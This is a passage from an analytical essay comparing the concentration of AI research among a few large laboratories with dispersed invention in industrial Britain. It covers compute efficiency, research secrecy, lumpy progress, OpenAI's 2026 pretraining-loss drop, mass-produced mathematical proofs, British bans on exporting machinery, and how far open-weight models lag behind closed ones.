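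Small developers did better at reducing the compute that models need. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach a modest score on the same test. It fell 50-fold among major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Tinkerers with little money have a strong reason to find efficiencies that a rich laboratory can ignore. They can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, so some of these gains may depend on a frontier developer first building the large model.

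Efficiency also varies within large developers. Even after Mertens and colleagues accounted for who made each model and when, some models used compute 41 times as effectively as others. Part of this variation reflects the models' different purposes. The variation also suggests that a large laboratory tries quite varied approaches, and that counting it as one searcher underestimates how widely it searches.

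### What laboratories publish and what they withhold

Five laboratories that keep their plans secret lose much of the benefit of coordinating their own staff, as the example with 1,000 ideas showed. Nobody knows how much work AI developers duplicate, because outsiders can't see their abandoned experiments. Rivals can copy a success described in a paper, but they may still repeat the failures that came before it. *Lean's Engine Reporter*, by contrast, listed both good and bad engines in Cornwall.

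AI companies seem to be publishing less of their research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that, among papers reporting experiments at five AI conferences, the share with an author from industry had declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021. The papers that companies still published described their methods more fully than academic papers did. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14 percent since 2020, while other researchers have paid more attention to the industry-funded papers. Both shares could have fallen partly because academics are publishing more.

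Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) says more directly that AI companies are withholding key information. *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton, 2026) describes Andy Konwinski's campaign to persuade academics to publish more openly as a response to frontier companies publishing less. Forecasters sometimes leave this out. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats better algorithms and hardware as available to every developer, though it acknowledges that companies may keep some innovations to themselves.

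More sharing would not necessarily speed up research. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 100 agents sharing one forum did worse than ten teams that each shared only within the team. Earlier research cited in their paper found that people in large groups also tend to settle on one solution too early. Secrecy between laboratories causes duplication, but it may also keep them from all making the same mistake. A company that expects rivals to copy its results immediately also has less reason to pay for the research.

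Governments can sometimes get a company to share its inventions while it keeps investing in research. *Inventing Modern Invention* (Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024) describes how AT&T, the American telephone monopoly that owned Bell Labs, agreed in 1956 to license its existing patents to American applicants without royalties in order to avoid being broken up. AT&T could still afford the research because its telephone business remained protected, and many other firms could use and improve on inventions such as the transistor. Such an agreement would hurt most companies, because few have a monopoly that secure.

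### When American invention moved into laboratories

Hartog, Neffke and colleagues provide the best large-scale evidence on what happens when laboratories take over from independent inventors. They digitised half a million pages of American patent yearbooks, covering about 1.6 million patents. They used census records to find the occupations of some of the inventors, and surveys of industrial laboratories to identify 2,504 patent owners, mostly companies, that had a laboratory.

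The researchers counted a patent as novel if no earlier patent had combined the same broad classes of technology. The measure is rough, because a new combination can be useless. But patents that another team had identified as breakthroughs by analysing patent text were 84 percent more likely to be novel in this sense.

American invention changed abruptly in the early 1920s. Until then, mechanics and other manual workers had dominated it, and people who invented together were often relatives. By the 1940s, engineers were responsible for a quarter of patents but made up only 0.7 percent of the workforce. Firms with research laboratories produced more than 40 percent of team patents. The share of novel patents, which had been falling, rose quickly from 1920 to 1950.

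Hartog and colleagues then compared different kinds of inventors in the same years. On average, 5.4 percent of patents were novel. The rate for teams in firms with laboratories was 3.3 percentage points higher than for lone independent inventors who were not engineers. Teams outside firms did no better than these lone inventors, so the benefit of teamwork seems to have depended on the organisation. A firm could bring together specialists who lived far apart and weren't related, and keep them collaborating for years.

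These are correlations, as Hartog and colleagues acknowledge. Laboratories may have hired people who would have been more inventive anywhere. Large firms also had more to gain from research, because they could apply an improvement to more production. The study measures novelty per patent, but comparing the two systems' speed would also require the cost of the research and the value of the inventions.

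Economic conditions also affected who kept inventing. Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the American R&D lab* reports that the number of scientists and engineers in industrial laboratories more than doubled between 1921 and 1927. The Great Depression then caused a large and lasting fall in independent invention, while big laboratories kept hiring. The laboratories' share may therefore have grown in the 1930s partly because they could survive a financial crisis. The Depression can't explain the earlier change in the early 1920s.

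After 1945, teams in firms gradually lost their lead in novelty, and from 1976 to 2000 they produced a smaller share of novel patents than independent teams. Hartog and colleagues could not separate firms with laboratories from other firms in this later period. They suggest that companies struggled to coordinate larger teams. A team of five has ten pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, while a team of fifty has 1,225. They also cite a 2019 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that today's very large research teams struggle to produce radically new ideas in science and technology.

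This suggests that a laboratory can lose its advantage even if it keeps its funding. It is not a direct argument against large laboratories, though, because a large company can use small teams. General Electric ran separate projects under one roof, and an AI developer can do the same with its staff and agents.

Research on AI papers offers some support for Neffke's comparison of today's technology companies with Bell Labs. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which papers from industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and to change the direction of later work. Those teams usually had more compute and better-known employers, which would attract citations even if their ideas were no better.

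At the frontier of AI, a few large laboratories probably make faster progress than hundreds of small ones would with the same money, mainly because the small ones could not test ideas at the scale where the largest gains appear. The evidence does not support merging the large laboratories into one. A merger would prevent some duplication but leave fewer independent judgements about what to try.

### More code than finished software

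Faster progress at the frontier does not mean equally fast progress in the economy. Software is a good test because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would have been using AI privately.

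Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent.

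The contrast between 180 and 30 percent is slightly misleading. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work on their own, because these can't release software directly. The gap is still large when comparing the same tools, with commits up 140 percent and releases up 30 percent.

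Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a program is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for extra review. At that elasticity, if code and review count equally at one stage of production, doubling the code while review stays the same would raise output by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

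The estimates come from observing developers who chose to adopt AI, and they leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Better agents could also take over more of the reviewing. But for the tools in the study, a laboratory that made its model write code twice as fast would have increased the supply of finished programs by a much smaller proportion. Adding reviewers, testers and people who understand what a particular business needs might have increased it more.

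Finished programs also need users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025 across four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be poor. People may also need time to find and adopt the good ones, in which case the benefits could come later, as in Britain, where productivity growth sped up only decades after the great inventions of the eighteenth century.

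## Do advances come in bigger jumps when few organisations make them?

Progress is lumpy when a few large advances account for most of it, and smooth when it comes from many small ones. In AI, ideas, investment, releases and effects can all be lumpy. Ideas are lumpy if one discovery is worth as much as hundreds of others. Investment is lumpy if a developer spends a large part of its budget on a single training run. Releases are lumpy if a company saves up months of work and publishes it in a day. Effects are lumpy if a small improvement makes a technology good enough for a job it couldn't do before.

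When there are few organisations, investment and releases are more likely to come in big jumps, because one company's decision covers a large part of the field. Having few organisations doesn't obviously make ideas bigger, yet much of the argument about takeoff has been about whether one team could find an idea big enough to put it far ahead of everyone else.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

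Robin Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects many systems around the world to share in it. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that one team could jump far ahead only if AI progress came in unusually large jumps. He writes that research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small advances, despite exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

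Hanson's main evidence is how citations are distributed among research papers. A study he quotes divided each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. The results for most disciplines followed the same roughly lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve. If those logarithms had a standard deviation of 1.1, for example, the top 1 percent of papers would receive 11 percent of the citations and the top 10 percent would receive 43 percent, but no single paper would dominate. Hanson argued that if machine learning depended on bigger ideas than other fields, its citations should be more unequally distributed than theirs, and he expected that they were not.

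Citations may be a poor measure of the size of an idea. Hanson acknowledged in a later addition to the post that they might reflect only a paper's rank within its field. The best paper in a field with one enormous breakthrough would then get no more citations than the best paper in a field of small improvements. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents would be more directly relevant.

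Hanson gave another example in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. A graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 is fairly smooth, and its biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He thinks this is partly because a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well, which spreads its benefits over time. Historians give much the same explanation for why Britain's macroinventions raised productivity slowly.

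Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could escape human control, offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence on the other side. This 2017 DeepMind program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using centuries of accumulated human knowledge, and became stronger than earlier programs that had used that knowledge. Yudkowsky emphasised how quickly it improved, and noted that it did so without an AI redesigning itself. He thought the result fit his own view much better than Hanson's.

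Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. In the interview he agreed that AlphaGo, the earlier version of the program, was a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

His comparison works best for someone who already expects occasional large jumps. Suppose a jump like AlphaGo Zero happens once in 20 years if Hanson is right, and once in four years if Yudkowsky is. Someone who initially gave Yudkowsky's view a 10 percent chance should raise it to 36 percent after seeing one such jump, and to 74 percent after seeing another the next year. So one jump is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though two are much stronger evidence.

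The dispute matters because lumpiness affects how much warning people get. Hanson explained that if human-level AI depended on a single discovery that would take two centuries to find on average, it would have about a half-percent chance of arriving next year. If it depended on thousands of small steps and most of them still lay ahead, the chance would be close to zero. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. AI has since advanced far faster than he expected, so he seems to have misjudged either the distance or the speed. This doesn't by itself show that progress was lumpy, because fast progress can also be smooth.

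### When small steps reach a threshold

A comment under Hanson's post describes how small advances can produce a sudden effect. Before the first atomic bomb, physicists and engineers made many improvements that each added nothing to the largest nuclear explosion anyone could cause. Together, they raised the maximum yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a blog post, compares the current state of AI to a pile of uranium that is about to sustain a chain reaction. The reaction depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. When *k* is below 1, one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons before the reaction dies out. Raising *k* from 0.97 to 0.98 increases the total from 33 to 50, and raising it to 0.99 increases the total to 100. If *k* rises by another 0.01, the total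 has no limit. The equivalent for AI might be the point at which each improvement enables the system to find at least one more of the same size.

A commenter under the post, evidently Hanson, complains that the critic rejects his use of historical trends without offering another way to estimate how fast things will happen. The complaint is fair, because physicists could calculate how much uranium they needed, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Still, the uranium example shows that Hanson's evidence about ideas can't settle whether their effects will be sudden, since every idea could be small and the effect could still be sudden.

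The bomb was also an unusually large investment. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people wrongly attribute the bomb's suddenness entirely to the physics of chain reactions, when much of the work was increasing the production of uranium and plutonium. With a hundredth of the money, the same scientists might have taken decades to accumulate the same amount of material, which would have given the world more time to see the bomb coming.

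### Why few actors make progress less steady

Advances can come in big jumps even when many organisations work in a field. Superconductivity research was spread across many groups in 1986, when researchers discovered a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at about 30 kelvin, close to what physicists had thought was the limit. Within a year, another group had found a related material that did so above 90 kelvin. Progress can also be smooth in a concentrated field, for instance if one company makes a hundred small improvements a year and puts each into use immediately.

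However, concentration removes some of the averaging that makes a field's progress steady. Suppose each actor's progress in a given year varies independently around its expected value, with a standard deviation of *s*. The field's progress is the average over all the actors, weighted by their shares. Its variance is *s*² times the sum of the squared shares, which is the concentration index, so its standard deviation is *s* times the square root of the index.

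The five leading American AI laboratories have an index of 0.22 for compute, so their total progress would vary by 0.47*s*. For 759 equal inventors, the number in Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sample, the index is 1/759 and total progress would vary by 0.04*s*. If each actor's expected progress is 10 percent a year and *s* is 10 percentage points, then, assuming a normal distribution, the five laboratories together would exceed 15 percent in about one year out of seven, while the 759 inventors together almost never would.

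This calculation depends heavily on the actors being independent. If their progress is correlated, they tend to have good years together, and averaging removes less of the variation. If every pair has the same correlation *r*, the variance is *s*² times [*r* + (1 − *r*) × index].

| Correlation between actors | Five AI laboratories | 759 equal inventors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47*s* | 0.04*s* |
| 0.1 | 0.55*s* | 0.32*s* |
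| 0.3 | 0.67*s* | 0.55*s* |
| 0.5 | 0.78*s* | 0.71*s* |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the difference in variability. The laboratories' total is thirteen times as variable as the inventors' when everyone is independent, but less than 25% more variable when the correlation is 0.3. Britain's inventors were not independent, since many of them learned from one another. A new macroinvention could also give hundreds of tweakers something to improve at the same time.

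AI laboratories share methods too, but they may adopt them at different times, so their progress need not speed up together. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, compares OpenAI and Anthropic on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same change in training, about a year apart.

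The example also shows that the average can be steadier than the frontier. If one of five equal laboratories doubles its pace, the average pace rises by only 20 percent. But people usually judge AI by the best model available, and once OpenAI had overtaken its competitors, the frontier accelerated as much as OpenAI did.

Another weakness of the calculation is that it treats a laboratory and a mechanic as equally variable. A laboratory can run many projects, and good luck in one may offset bad luck in another. If each of the five laboratories ran 150 independent projects of equal size, each as variable as one inventor, their combined progress would vary by only about 0.04*s*, the same as for the 759 inventors. Concentration therefore makes progress less steady mainly when a company's projects succeed or fail together, which could happen because they all depend on one large training run or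 because the same managers chose them all.

The square-root rule also fails if a few successes are vastly larger than the rest. In the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, used earlier to compare workshops with laboratories, the standard deviation is infinite, so the rule doesn't apply. With an exponent of 1.5, typical fluctuations in the average shrink with the cube root of the number of actors, not the square root. Going from five equal actors to 759 then makes progress about five times steadier, rather than twelve. If successes are unequal enough in size, even a very dispersed field will have sudden jumps.

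### Large jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. For example, if a speed record had been rising by one mile an hour each year and a new machine beat it by 150, that would be a 150-year jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports that 20 of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least 100 years.

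The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain large jumps, so these proportions are not typical of technology. AI Impacts (2015) describes the resulting frequency of jumps as a loose upper bound. Many of the jumps also depended on uncertain readings of the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump of more than 100 years that clearly departed from that trend.

One of the ten was the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in the size of warships. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and Grace found that the jump shrinks to 11 to 13 years if one expects the acceleration to continue. How sudden an advance looks can therefore depend almost entirely on which curve a forecaster fits to the earlier data.

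Other jumps came from steady progress reaching a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then became faster every year, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did so in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ship. Grace points out that people who watch underlying trends can sometimes predict such jumps. A ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so anyone following the range of rockets in the 1950s could have forecast a sudden increase in the speed of intercontinental weapons.

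Eight of the ten events on the list were large projects that one organisation or group of backers had to pay for as a whole: an Egyptian pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, a giant German gun and the first intercontinental missile. None of these would have been much use half-finished. By contrast, Cornish mine owners could improve their engines a little at a time, and the engines' average duty more than doubled over three decades without any comparable jump.

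This fits the idea that large, infrequent investments cause large, infrequent advances, but the evidence is weak because AI Impacts didn't set out to compare concentrated fields with dispersed ones. Bridges and monuments are expensive whether or not they break records, so the list partly reflects which trends the researchers examined.

Breaking a record by a wide margin also didn't guarantee a large effect. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month. It took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

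### A few ideas behind most of the gains

The best evidence that advances in AI have come in big jumps is from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to trace the improvement in training methods to individual innovations. They estimate that by 2023 developers could match the results of the older LSTM design with 1/3,360 of the compute. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch to the transformer, 3.7 to a better division of compute between model size and training data, and 2.6 to all the other changes in their reconstruction.

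These factors multiply, so Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain, and the transformer and the better use of data together account for 88 percent. The researchers conclude that algorithmic progress has been more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes in design.

Their reconstruction may leave out a good deal. An earlier study they cite estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold, which is 6.5 times their figure. They suggest that the difference could include better data and many small innovations. Even if small innovations explained the whole difference, the two large changes would still account for nearly three quarters of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. They also extrapolated the factor of 352 from very small models.

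The transformer was a single large advance, but its effects arrived gradually. Its advantage grew with scale, from a factor of about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017 to 352 at those of 2023. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a new design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in one 100,000 times larger. The improvement would look like a big jump to someone who compared the old and new designs only at the larger size, but steady to someone who compared them at every size in between.

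Progress since the transformer may also have come from smaller steps. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Much of the work on data seems a lot like tweaking, since it consisted of collecting more web pages, extracting the text properly and filtering out the worst of it.

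Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models. They also think better designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, which their measure of efficiency doesn't capture. Even their 2019 recipe used a transformer, so they left out the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that one big idea was followed by years of refinement.

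Neither gives much reason to think that concentration leads to bigger ideas. Researchers developed the transformer with far less compute than a frontier developer has now.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Lumpy investment may explain the most striking recent break in the data on AI progress. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), reported measurements of how well the company's models predict text. These cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text by predicting what comes next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely options.

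OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it. Nine months at the new rate would reduce the loss more than four years at the old rate would.

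The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's history explains most of this. For about two years, the company had failed to scale up pretraining. Then, around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements, but the company put them into a large new model only after solving its pretraining problems. It had also accumulated unused computing power, which allowed it to scale up several times within a few months.

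Suppose a company's researchers find improvements that would cut its models' loss by 0.05 every year for three years, but the company uses none of them until the end. The loss of its published models would stay flat for three years and then fall by 0.15 all at once, even though the research had advanced at a steady pace.

The published figures are consistent with this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then improved hugely between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. But gw presents the explanation only as a baseline for other explanations to improve on. AI's growing share of the research could also have contributed. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz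 doubts this, but notes that the sample of code was small.

If gw is right, one company's delay and recovery produced a visible break in the record of AI progress. A single workshop in industrial Britain could also have spent two unproductive years and then caught up, but hardly anyone outside the trade would have noticed. British progress as a whole would have shown such a break only if hundreds of workshops had stalled at the same time.

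The size of the jump depends on the measure. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves this stage out.

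OpenAI's models became much more capable while their loss hardly changed. In 2026 the reverse seems to have happened. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss broke with its previous trend while two broader indices of capability did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Capability had already sped up before then, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models. But the change nostalgebraist describes was a doubling at each company, much less than a sevenfold increase.

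None of this had put one company far ahead by early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. In March, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time, and to DeepSeek's best model, rated 1,424, about 61 percent of the time. These narrow gaps support Hanson's prediction that no team would leap far ahead. However, the ordinary questions people ask on Arena may not reveal differences in research ability, and OpenAI's loss had only just begun to fall quickly.

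### Hundreds of mathematical results in one day

Concentration also has the simpler effect of making releases larger and less frequent, even when a field progresses at the same rate. Suppose progress is a steady one unit a month, and every developer publishes its work twice a year. With five equal developers, a release worth 1.2 units appears about every five weeks. With 759, about four releases appear every day, each worth less than a hundredth of a unit.

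In an extreme example from mathematics, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372, the model solved 63 percent completely and special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the unsuccessful attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, a tiny amount for a company that spends billions on compute.

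The release was part of a larger wave of advances. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind made headlines in mid-2025 by matching the world's best secondary-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Little more than a year later, AI systems had become superhuman at solving open problems. djbinder thinks this is unprecedented in the history of science.

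A threshold could have produced much of this wave even if the models improved steadily. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 problems follows a bell curve, and a model solves every problem below its own level of ability. At three standard deviations below the average difficulty, it would solve about five problems; at two below, about 90; and at one below, about 630. Equal steps in ability would therefore produce a few results at first and then hundreds. This can't be the whole explanation, because real problems differ in kind as well as difficulty, but it makes the number of solved problems a poor guide to how suddenly the models improved.

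When one model works on many problems, the results are also correlated, which weakens the square-root rule. If 4,000 mathematicians each had an independent 9 percent chance of solving a problem, they would solve about 360, and the total would rarely differ from this by more than 40 because their good and bad luck would largely cancel out. When all the attempts depend on the same model, raising its success rate from 1 percent to 9 percent takes the total from 40 to 360 in a single step.

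djbinder compares the shock to mathematicians with what professional Go players experienced after AlphaGo. The comparison is also relevant to Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky. AlphaGo Zero mastered one game, so Hanson could reasonably call it narrow. The proofs in OpenAI's release covered most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples. That is a much broader jump, and its speed fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than Hanson's.

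However, it came from more than one team. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a major partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the whole hypothesis.

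OpenAI's decision to publish so much on one day made the wave look more sudden than it was. If mathematicians everywhere could have used the same model as soon as it was ready, they would probably have announced the proofs separately over several weeks. The number of problems solved that autumn might have been about the same or higher.

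## How long can a leader keep its methods from its rivals?

From 1718 to 1843, Britain used the law to keep industrial skills or machines at home. An act of 1718 punished people who recruited British craftsmen to work abroad. In 1750 Parliament banned exports of tools for making wool and silk. It extended the ban to cotton and linen machinery in 1774 and to many metalworking tools in the 1780s. Workers regained the right to leave in 1824. The government licensed some machinery exports from 1825 but restricted exports of most textile machines until 1843.

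According to The Gazette, the British government's official journal, anyone convicted of recruiting workers to go abroad had to pay £500 for each worker and spend twelve months in jail. A worker who stayed abroad could lose his property in Britain and the king's protection. If one witness swore that a worker was preparing to leave, a magistrate could demand a financial guarantee and jail him if he couldn't give it. The Gazette also lists a £100 fine for captains who knowingly carried banned tools. Customs officers who seized such tools kept half the money from their sale.

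These laws were hard to enforce. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (2012) uses the Board of Trade's records to show that the policy became increasingly contradictory. In 1825 the MP Joseph Hume reported that customs officers found it very difficult to tell banned machines from permitted ones, and in 1843 another speaker quoted a committee's conclusion that the law on machinery "could not be executed" (both in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates).

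British manufacturers also disagreed about the laws. Textile firms wanted to keep the best machines from foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell to them. In his 1832 chapter *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage wrote that the ban sacrificed the machine makers' interests. In Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, a speaker complained that British firms had been unable to fill £20,000 worth of orders, while skilled machine builders were emigrating to make the same goods abroad.

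Repeal doesn't prove that the laws had no effect. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, William Huskisson and other politicians who followed Adam Smith also thought it unjust to restrict where people could work.

### Three emigrants and a 19-year delay

John Holker worked as a cloth finisher in Manchester until he joined the Jacobite rebellion of 1745. He escaped from prison to France, where he opened a cotton works in Rouen in 1752 with the French government's support. He secretly returned to England to recruit workers. In about 1771 his son obtained a spinning jenny from Lancashire, only a few years after James Hargreaves invented the machine.

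France was slow to use the spinning jenny. Robert Allen cites figures of about 900 jennies in France in 1790 and about 20,000 in Britain, and attributes the difference to lower French wages. If he is right, Britain kept its lead in jennies long after the design was no longer secret.

William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building wool-spinning machines in 1799 at Verviers, in what is now Belgium. In 1817 his son John founded a works at Seraing that made steam engines and other machinery for customers across the Continent. Once emigrants were building machines abroad, British customs officers could do little to stop the technology from spreading further.

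Samuel Slater took cotton spinning to the United States. He had served his apprenticeship under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, and sailed for New York in 1789. He told no one his trade and carried no drawings. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, had already bought spinning machines based on Arkwright's, but his workers could not get them to run properly. Slater rebuilt them with local craftsmen, and the machines were spinning cotton by December 1790, within a year of his arrival in Rhode Island.

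Arkwright opened his water-powered mill at Cromford, in Derbyshire, in 1771, so the technology took about 19 years to cross the Atlantic. It took about 13 years to reach Germany, where the merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had a similar mill running near Düsseldorf by 1784 and named it Cromford. The ban probably caused only part of either delay. Americans were at war with Britain for eight of those 19 years and had little capital to invest in factories.

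Skills were slow to spread because they took an apprenticeship to learn. Brown had the machines, but he lacked someone who knew how to adjust them, which faults to expect and what good yarn should look like. The same skills were hard to police because Slater carried them in his memory, which a customs officer could not search. One skilled emigrant could save a foreign manufacturer years of trial and error, so even a law that stopped most emigrants could fail.

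### How far behind are open-weight models?

For AI, the lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Nobody can measure that in advance, so researchers estimate how long ago the best closed model, whose weights its developer keeps private, was as good as today's best open-weight model.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. Both estimates use an index that combines many tests of capability. Other estimates range from two to ten months.

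| What researchers tested | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| The same general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Another general index, when the weights came out | 2024 to 2026 | usually 2 to 6 months |
| Public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
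| Cybersecurity, UK government tests | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, UK government tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. For its four-month estimate, Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of recalculations from resampled test results. Under a stricter standard that required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. By those scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind. But each score was uncertain by several points, so Kimi and Gemini 3 Pro might have been equally capable.

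The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model but was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so measuring on release day gives the shortest lag. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

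Estimates of the lag vary most with the choice of tests. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, or create practice tasks that closely resemble them. This is harder with private benchmarks, on which open models are about 8 to 10 months behind closed ones. Epoch AI thinks open developers may work harder than closed ones to raise their public scores, in which case its own index understates the lag. However, the private figure could be too high. Testers often run open models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in those companies' software can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some questions in one private benchmark, which may have helped its closed models.

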